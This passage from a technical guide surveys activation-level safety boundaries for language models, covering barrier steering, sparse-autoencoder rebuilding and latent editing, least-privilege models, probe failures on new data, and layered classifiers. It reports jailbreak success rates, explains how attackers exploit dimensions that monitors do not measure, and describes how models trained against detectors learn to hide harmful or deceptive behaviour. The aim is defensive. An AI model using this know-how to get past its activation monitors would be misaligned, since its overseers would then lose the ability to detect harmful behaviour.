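In the first row, the path was inside the region, and the correction keeps it there. In the second, the path was already outside, and the correction brings the activation closer to the region but not inside it. With α = 1, the activation would end at (4, 1), well inside. The correction doesn't change the first number, because it has no effect on b.

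Real barriers are more complicated than this one. Tran and colleagues train small neural networks on activations from safe and unsafe replies. As with the polytope's facets, an unsafe activation has to violate only one barrier. To enforce K barriers at once, they combine them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h)))

B is never above the smallest individual barrier, so if B is at least zero, every barrier is too. A large κ keeps B close to the smallest barrier. With 14 barriers and κ = 100, B is at most 0.026 below it.

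The researchers trained 14 barriers separately, each on one category of harm, so a bank could add one for a new kind of fraud without retraining the others. They tested the barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model. It gave harmful replies to 22.8% of the test prompts without a barrier, 4.7% with a single barrier on average, and 0.9% with all 14. When they used flat boundaries instead of curved ones, the rate with all 14 was 2.9%.

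### How well BarrierSteer worked

For the main tests, Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested them on 80 others, using the same nine kinds of attack for both. They used a tenth attack, which adapts to the defended model, only for testing. Each cell shows the percentage before and after adding BarrierSteer with α = 0.01. GSM8K is the school mathematics benchmark.

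| Model | Success of nine attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5, 0.0 | 70.0, 53.0 | 28.0, 32.0 | 71.9, 71.9 | 74.2, 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2, 0.8 | 74.0, 19.6 | 20.4, 21.0 | 64.7, 63.1 | 64.2, 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1, 1.3 | 72.0, 1.6 | 41.6, 43.4 | 46.5, 46.6 | 20.9, 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9, 0.7 | 62.0, 24.8 | 27.6, 29.4 | 55.7, 55.7 | 24.9, 13.0 |

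This is a strong result against the nine attacks, though the test used new requests with familiar kinds of attack. A Safety Polytope trained on the same data left attack success rates between 5.4% and 23.9%. The adaptive attack was much harder to stop, especially on Gemma, where the result also varied widely between training runs.

Qwen2-1.5B lost almost half of its mathematics score, although Tran and colleagues describe the models' abilities as preserved. The size of the corrections probably didn't cause the drop, because the score was just as low when the corrections were a tenth as strong. Three other methods that edit the same layer, including the polytope, caused nearly the same drop.

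Raising α makes the model safer but much less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, α = 0.1 halved the adaptive attack's success rate to 12.7%, but the model refused 60% of the harmless prompts. At α = 1, it refused 77% of them and its MMLU score fell to 37.8%. An operator can change α without retraining, so a bank could start with a low value and raise it only for conversations that look suspicious.

The formula is also fast. Each corrected token took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for the polytope's 100-step search.

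### What the guarantee covers

Tran and colleagues prove that their corrected step satisfies the barrier condition for B. A path inside the learned set therefore stays inside, and a path outside moves back towards it, with the violation shrinking exponentially.

This conclusion assumes that the barriers are smooth, which they are by design, and that the step between two tokens describes well how the activation moves nearby. The second assumption holds only approximately, because the activation jumps from one token to the next, and a long jump across a sharply curved boundary could end outside the region.

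The theorem does not show that the learned set is safe. The barriers come from labelled examples, and the proof holds even if those labels were wrong or missed some dangers. Suppose none of the unsafe examples involved posing as the tax office. The barriers may then stay positive while the assistant writes a fraudulent letter, and the guarantee would still hold. The researchers acknowledge this limit and add that the guarantee applies to the model's activations rather than to the text it produces.

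BarrierSteer is therefore a blocklist, like the polytope. Its correction formula would work just as well with a barrier built from permitted examples, such as a limit on the distance from familiar activity, as long as the barrier is smooth. Nobody has yet shown that this combination preserves a model's abilities.

### The choice that rebuilding forces

Rebuilding the activation from permitted latents alone is the most literal way to enforce the list. The software encodes the activation, sets every latent outside the list to zero, and decodes the rest. But the SAE's reconstruction ĥ misses part of the original activation h, leaving an error e = h − ĥ, so the builder also has to decide what to do with e.

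Suppose the four numbers in an activation measure payments, threats, the due date of a bill, and posing as the tax office. The dictionary has latents only for payments and threats, and slightly understates both. The SAE splits the activation h = (4, 1, 0.8, 0.6) into ĥ = (3.8, 0.8, 0, 0) and e = (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6). The list permits payments.

| What the builder does with e | Payments | Threats | Due date | Posing as tax office |
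|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps all of it | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Shrinks it to half its size | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Keeps it, but removes the part that a probe for the tax office detects | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Dropping e stops the fraud but also removes the due date, so the assistant may invent one. Keeping e leaves both in place. Shrinking e weakens both equally, because we can't tell from its size which part is harmful.

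Keeping e also changes what kind of rule this is. If P is the permitted list and d_j is the direction of latent j, the permitted latents plus the error come to

h′ = h − (sum of z_j d_j over every latent j outside P)

An allowlist that keeps the error starts with the original activation and subtracts only the directions of latents that the builder did not permit. It is therefore a blocklist of those latents. The blocklist may be very long, but a concept without a latent passes through it untouched.

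The last row of the table is the most practical compromise, but its probe works only for dangers someone has already identified. Another option is to rebuild only the activations that fail a check. This avoids degrading ordinary replies, but the check has to be good enough to catch the activations that need rebuilding.

### What it costs to drop the error

Jin and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations with dictionary reconstructions, and their better dictionaries scored about 0.96 out of 1 for preserving the model's predictions. The missing 0.04 is worse than it sounds, because on the usual version of this scale, 0 is the damage from setting the activation to zero, which ruins the model. If zeroing the activation raised the average prediction loss by 10, a score of 0.96 would mean a rise of 0.4, and the model would typically give the correct next token a third less probability.

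That measurement was made with every latent kept. A list that permits only some of them would remove more, and applying it at several layers would probably increase the damage.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran six models, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, with an SAE inserted at one middle layer, so that every later layer received ĥ instead of h. They singled out no latents, so the method was closer to a very generous allowlist than a blocklist. It permits anything the dictionary can describe and discards the rest. As background, they cite a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee, which found that reconstruction errors can shift a model's behaviour.

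One test used GCG, an attack that searches for a meaningless string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Even when the search could use the inserted SAE, its median success rate was 19%, compared with 55% on the unmodified models. The success rate of a second attack, BEAST, fell from 19% to 10%. The gains were smaller on 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts. The average rate of harmful replies fell from 23% to 16% when measured with one classifier, and from 45% to 41% with another.

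Dropping the error also made one model less safe. Without any attack, Llama 8B gave harmful replies to 26.1% of harmful requests with the SAE, up from 18.8% without it. Some of the activity that supports refusal was apparently in the part the dictionary missed. The average rate across all six models fell from 30.9% to 16.0%.

The protection was strongest when the SAE reproduced the activation from the fewest latents. On Gemma 9B, strings that GCG had found on the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active latents per token and 21.2% with about 310. Saiyed and colleagues interpret this as a bottleneck that makes attacks harder to construct. A simpler possibility is that a cruder reconstruction damages the model, making it worse at following any instruction, including a harmful one. They did not benchmark general ability, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

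The choice of layer also mattered. The same strings succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 9B, but 51.4% of the time with it at layer 35. By layer 35, the attack had probably already affected activity that the SAE reproduces well.

A builder considering a full rebuild should therefore first measure the model's ability on the tasks it will perform. A bank, for example, could check whether the reconstruction preserves the dates, amounts and names in 1,000 ordinary letters.

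### Steering with a list of latents

Two recent methods avoid most of the reconstruction problem by editing selected latents and leaving everything else in place. Both are blocklists.

Assogba and colleagues call their method CC-Delta. They placed each harmful request inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play template. They compared latents on the words of the request with and without the jailbreak, and kept those that changed consistently. While the model runs, the software shifts these latents back by the average change, multiplied by a chosen strength, and adds e back.

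Because the decoder is linear and e returns at the end, the whole edit reduces to adding one fixed vector:

h′ = h + v

where v is the sum of the chosen latents' directions, each multiplied by its shift. The operator can calculate v once and never run the SAE again, which cut the time per token from 0.9–2.2 milliseconds to less than 0.1. But the software then adds the same vector to every activation, whether or not anything is wrong. The dictionary has helped to choose a direction, and no check on the model's activity remains.

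The next table shows the results at settings where none of three ability measures fell by more than 10 percentage points. Instruction following, measured by IFEval, fell the most.

| Model | Safety, no defence | Safety, CC-Delta | Safety, text filter | IFEval, before and after CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9% | 63.3% | 82.2% | 65.7%, 56.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 70.5% | 84.3% | 81.1%, 71.9% |
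| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 74.1% | 82.5% | 84.5%, 77.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3% | 70.4% | 78.9% | 80.2%, 72.8% |

At these settings, the ordinary text filter was safer on all four models. CC-Delta can raise safety much further, to about 99%, but its output is then mostly unreadable. For the same gain in safety, it usually preserved more of the model's ability than earlier methods that steer with raw activations. It also worked against kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data.

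In Llama, all of the top 25 latents that CC-Delta selected were weaker inside a jailbreak than in the plain request, and 19 of them never responded in the jailbreak examples. A rule that only forbids unlisted latents can't detect when a latent stops responding. To catch such attacks, the permitted list would also need minimum strengths for some latents, such as those that normally respond when a request is harmful. Suresh and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with extra latents in successful jailbreaks, but they examined the last token of the prompt, whereas CC-Delta examines the request itself. A builder should probably check both places.

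*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) edits two groups of latents. It lets the model begin an answer, then finds the latents that most support that beginning and sets them to zero. During the first part of the new answer, it also strengthens a fixed group of latents linked to refusal. Used alone, the first edit reduced harmful replies, but many of the resulting answers were harmless without being refusals. The second alone produced more refusals but still left many harmful answers. Removing forbidden activity doesn't by itself specify what the model should write instead, and rebuilding has the same problem.

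The method was tested on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary work, such as one to launder money through a film's crowdfunding campaign.

| | No steering | REINS | REINS with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Clear refusals | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |

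The gate compares the latents in the prompt with those typical of harmful prompts, and switches the steering on only if they are similar enough. The gate restored almost all of the lost ability while reducing safety very little. The starting figure of 90.3% is high partly because the researchers revised the requests until this model answered them. On three other collections, the unsteered model gave harmful answers about half the time.

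Using a low-compute check to decide when to intervene seems worth copying for any kind of correction. The permitted region can serve as that check. The bank's assistant would run normally on familiar requests and lose ability only on the few that fall outside the region.

### Training the model to stay inside

A developer can also change the weights so that the model produces familiar activity without any correction while it runs. Suresh and colleagues did this with the jailbreak prompts from their study of unfamiliar latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the SAE's latents over prompts that had failed to jailbreak the model, which gave a reference vector z̄. They then trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, in the attention parts of the layers before layer 19. For each jailbreak that had succeeded, training reduced

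‖z(h) − z̄‖²

where z(h) contains the latents at the last token of the prompt. The original weights stayed fixed, and only the adapters changed.

On 1,988 prompts not used in training, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The model's MMLU score dropped by 0.09%, and it refused 3.0% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 3.5% before. Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for screening prompts, flagged 48.3% of those same harmless prompts. The training caused much smaller losses than the steering methods did. However, the training and test prompts all came from the WildJailbreak collection, so the result may not hold for other kinds of attack.

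The adapters pull activations towards a single reference point, the average of the failed attacks. A region would be less restrictive, because a developer could penalise only the part of an activation that lies outside it, but Suresh and colleagues did not test this. Their method also needs labelled successes and failures, so a developer must still know what a violation looks like.

They applied the same method to an unrelated problem. Llama answered 49.5% of questions exactly right when the passages were transcribed from speech and contained misheard words. Training that pulled its latents towards those for the clean text raised this to 58.3%. Its score on clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so much of the gain may have come from general practice with this kind of passage.

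An SAE can no longer serve as an independent check once a model has been trained against it, because the adapters learn to make its readings look familiar. They could in principle do that without making the model behave better, although the replies show that behaviour did improve in this case. A developer should monitor the model with a separate detector kept out of training, preferably at another layer.

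Training suits a service with heavy traffic and a stable permission, since it adds almost nothing to the cost of each reply. It is a poor fit for a bank that changes its rules every month, or for a permission that differs between customers.

### Limiting the computation

All of these methods require some description of permitted or forbidden activity. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes least-privilege language models, which can use only a limited amount of their network for a given request. The name comes from computer security, where least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires.

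The design has three parts. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as the user's role or the model's uncertainty. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege level, g. An enforcer then restricts the model to that level.

The enforcer works on the weight matrices inside the layers. It replaces a matrix W with a sum of simple pieces, arranged in a fixed order, and uses only the first g of them:

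W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Each B_i is a column of numbers and each A_i is a row. Suppose W has two pieces and, for some input, the first produces (2, 0) and the second (0, 0.5). At g = 2 the output is (2, 0.5), and at g = 1 it is (2, 0). If B₁ points along the first axis, no input can make this matrix produce a nonzero second entry while g = 1. A prompt can't override this restriction, though it might override an instruction to refuse. The operator can lift the restriction for the next request by raising g again.

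Cutting pieces from an ordinary model would badly damage it, so Rauba and colleagues train the pieces further. Each time, they use both the full set and a randomly chosen smaller one, so that the model still works at low settings.

In tests, Pythia-1B, a small open model, judged whether strings of brackets were balanced. At low privilege, it could still solve easy strings but was less accurate on hard ones. An allocator could therefore start with a low privilege level, g, and raise it whenever the model was uncertain. This method reached accuracy targets of 80–95% with less privilege on average than a fixed setting, but it had to run the model more than once on hard cases.

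They also reduced individual blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most reductions had little effect, but a few affected some subjects much more than others. They found combinations that lowered the model's scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while largely preserving its scores elsewhere. The search required test questions in each subject, but nobody had to label a chemistry latent.

The evidence comes from very small models, and Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompts or further training might recover a suppressed ability. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information past any reduced matrix, so limiting one layer doesn't stop other layers from doing similar work.

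If the allocator raises privilege whenever the model is uncertain, it will also raise it for a difficult harmful request. The operator needs to cap privilege according to the user or the job, so that a member of the public can never unlock the chemistry that a verified pharmacist might need.

This approach suits harms that require rare skill. It would do little for the bank, because a fraudulent payment reminder takes no more skill to write than an honest one. Any privilege level that allows honest reminders will probably allow fraudulent ones too.

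## Testing the boundary under new inputs and attack

A finished boundary will have to handle texts unlike the ones its builder used, either because customers write in ways that nobody anticipated or because someone is trying to get past the check.

### Probes that failed on new data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using activations from seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe's input was the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions, with at most 500 texts from each.

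On other texts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. The researchers then tried collections that the probes had never seen. These are four of the 14 results:

| Model | Harmful training texts | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
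| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Across all models, accuracy fell by 4–21 percentage points on the new harmless texts and by 56–99 points on the new harmful ones. Since HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, a score near zero means the probe classified almost all of them as harmless.

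The study reports accuracy but not AUROC, so the probes may still have scored harmful requests above harmless ones, in which case a new threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy. But a deployed boundary has a fixed threshold, and these probes would have failed without warning.

### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues argue that the probes had learned surface patterns. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the familiar collections, usually scoring above 95%. This shows that the familiar test was easy, but it doesn't show that the probes relied on the same words.

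In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of these cleaned requests as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded the cleaned requests, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

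When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right at least 96% of the time on every collection. The probes had not learned to make this distinction, and their training data did not require it, because style alone was enough to separate the two collections.

### More varied training data

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a probe on all but one of 18 prompt collections (105,000 prompts in total) and tested it on the one left out. Repeating this for each collection gave an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.996 on an ordinary test, where training and test prompts come from the same collections. Across four models, the ordinary test overstated AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points.

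The broader training data probably helped. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probes detected 91% of AdvBench when trained without AdvBench, and 43% of HarmBench when trained without HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' probes, each trained on a single collection, detected 15–42% of AdvBench and 8–29% of HarmBench. The studies also used different classifiers, so the data may not explain the whole improvement.

Some shortcuts remained. A classifier could identify a prompt's collection from its SAE latents 97% of the time. Of the harm classifier's 50 most heavily weighted latents, 28% in Llama and 44% in Gemma 3 27B lost at least half their weight when Fomin left out a particular collection. Deleting these latents from the Llama classifier barely changed its AUROC, because other latents carried similar information.

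Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give the best evidence that scale helps. They trained probes to detect false statements, using about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, and tested them on AI agents secretly pursuing a second task. Detection improved with more training data in all three models. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that was given the agents' actions but not their reasoning. These probes also took input from many layers and tokens, which made them more capable than the probes that had failed.

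A probe can fail when inputs are longer than those it was trained on. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that a linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of cyberattack requests placed among large amounts of computer code. The probe averaged its score over every token, so a short request hardly affected the result. A probe that took the highest score from any short window of tokens missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. Another design missed none of the attacks but flagged 82% of the ordinary prompts, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate for the same kind of text.

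### Why an attacker has room

The texts in these tests weren't tailored to a particular boundary, but an attacker can search for texts that a boundary handles badly. As with the inequalities described earlier, if a rule uses only 200 independent linear quantities, such as probe scores, an activation in a 4,096-dimensional space can change in 3,896 independent directions without affecting any of them, however elaborate the rule is. On average, only about 5% of a random change's squared length lies in the directions that the rule measures.

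This count overstates an attacker's freedom. Someone who can only type text cannot set the activations directly, and many of the unmeasured directions may have no effect on the reply. A long permitted list also forbids far more than 4,096 latents, so together those latents can measure every dimension. But a forbidden latent stays at zero until the activation crosses its threshold, so the activation can still move some distance in any direction without triggering one, in addition to any change the list allows in the reconstruction error.

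An activation inside the region shows only what the model represents at one layer. It does not prove how the model will behave, because later layers process the activation further. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) recovered suppressed behaviour, some of it harmful, while the monitored features stayed near their permitted values. Whether a reply is harmful may also depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a customer who is sent a debt reminder really owes the money.

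A good result on new collections therefore doesn't show that a boundary can withstand attack, as Fomin also warns. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Training against the detector

Training can make a boundary fail in a similar way, even without an attacker. If a developer rewards a model for staying inside the permitted region, the model may learn to pass the detector's check while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

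*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that readily answered harmful requests. Training pushed the activations of their replies to the permitted side of either a single probe or a polytope with 16 facets. With a fixed detector, the activations crossed to the permitted side but the replies stayed harmful, and the polytope did no better than the single probe. When the researchers kept updating the detector during training, harmful replies fell substantially and the models kept most of their general ability. A new probe trained afterwards could still detect harmfulness about as well as before.

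Even the successful training had an odd effect. The models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The recipe is harmless, but the developer would learn of the reinterpretation only by reading the replies.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* studied a more realistic case, in which a model learning to program could cheat by writing the expected test results into its code. Training against a deception detector could either leave the model honest or teach it to hide its deception from the detector.

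A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms applies a weaker form of this pressure, which is easy to overlook, by favoring versions that do not set off the detector. The separate detector that a developer keeps out of training should therefore also be kept out of model selection.

### A test plan

Before testing, the builder should fix the layer, the tokens, the threshold and the response to a violation. Changing any of these after seeing the results requires new test texts. For the bank, the plan could be:

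1. **Hold out whole categories of harm.** List ten kinds of misuse, such as posing as an official or revealing another customer's balance. Build the boundary without any examples of one kind, test it on that kind, and repeat for the others. A one-class detector needs this test too if harmful examples helped to choose its settings.
2. **Include unfamiliar harmless inputs.** Try other languages, bad spelling, very long documents, and letters that mention a death or a crime for innocent reasons. Report the false-positive rate for each group, since an average can hide a group that the boundary nearly always flags.
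3. **Measure behaviour as well as features.** Have people judge a sample of replies, including those that passed. The most important number is how many harmful replies had only permitted activations. If the system corrects activations, check that the corrected replies are still usable.
4. **Report detection at a fixed false-positive rate.** Choose the rate from the number of alarms that staff can handle.
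5. **Repeat the tests after every change to the model,** including fine-tuning.
6. **Pay outsiders to attack the whole system,** and tell them how it works.

A model can represent different harms quite differently, so success on one category is weak evidence of success on another. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied AI agents that use tools and found that the direction for harmful content was nearly at right angles to the direction for unsafe tool use, such as making a payment when the user had asked only for a review. A linear probe trained on six benchmarks had an average F1 of 80.7% on new examples from those benchmarks. The average fell to 62.6% when the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn.

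The builder also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions less weight than missed attacks, because some mistakes there were acceptable. A bank might choose different weights, but it should set them before seeing the results.

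### Testing after a model update

A boundary can stop working when the model changes, even if the inputs stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models in 12 ways, and retested the unchanged probes. After fine-tuning, 43–54% of the probes lost at least 5 points of AUROC. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, only 1–3% did. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those for refusal were the most stable.

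AUROC understated the damage. For probes for harmful requests, the median loss was 2.4 points in AUROC but 10 points in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

A fixed threshold's false-positive rate can also change sharply while AUROC stays almost the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with an updated version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose to 15.12%, so a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would go from 1,000 false alarms to about 15,000. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, because it depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, not on the threshold.

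After a model update, the operator can correct the false-positive rate simply by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This returned the rate to its target in all nine tests for which Shire and Kim report it. Duan restored probes without new labels by mapping the new model's activations back to the old model's. But Shire and Kim found that this kind of repair often left the false-positive rate well off target, so the operator should still reset the threshold afterwards.

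### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the bank tests 300 harmful requests and the boundary catches all of them. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The limit depends on the number of trials:

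| Independent trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The trials have to be independent. If the 300 requests are ten rewordings of each of 30 ideas, and the rewordings of an idea all succeed or fail together, the bank has only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%. A single failure in 300 independent trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

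The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, so it doesn't cover new kinds of fraud or attackers who look for weak spots. If the failure rate is 1%, even someone who doesn't look for weak spots has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Operators should therefore also limit repeated attempts and review accounts that trigger many alarms.

### Internal checks as one layer of several

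Deployed systems combine probes with other safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction. A linear probe monitors Claude's activations throughout every conversation. If the probe's score is high enough, a second language model also scores the conversation, and the final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

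In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack this system and three others. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
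|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and at the third's, about 1.7, so finding only one could be luck. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model.

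An allowed region, like a one-class detector with a 5% false-positive rate, could serve as the first filter in such a system. The bank would still need a separate text filter and outcome monitoring for harms that the region permits.

The internal check adds more protection when its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. Suppose a text filter and an internal check each miss 10% of harmful replies. If their errors are independent, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same replies, 10% still do. Their false alarms also add up if either check can stop a reply.

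There is good evidence that internal checks can detect things that text checks cannot. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. The transcripts had the same form, but a probe detected 94% of the lies with a 3% false-positive rate. Jiao and Anderson tested three guard models on pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and actions but different tool descriptions. The guards' own verdicts identified the unsafe transcript no better than chance, yet a direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

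In Anthropic's tests, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But the probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so they may all fail on inputs that the data doesn't cover. A probe that has mostly learned surface wording, like those in *False Sense of Security*, may add little to a text filter.

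The bank can measure the benefit by running the internal check on harmful replies that its text filter missed. Suppose the filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful replies. If the internal check catches 60 of those, the share that gets through falls from 10% to 4%. If it catches only five, it adds little, even if it detects 90% of all 1,000.
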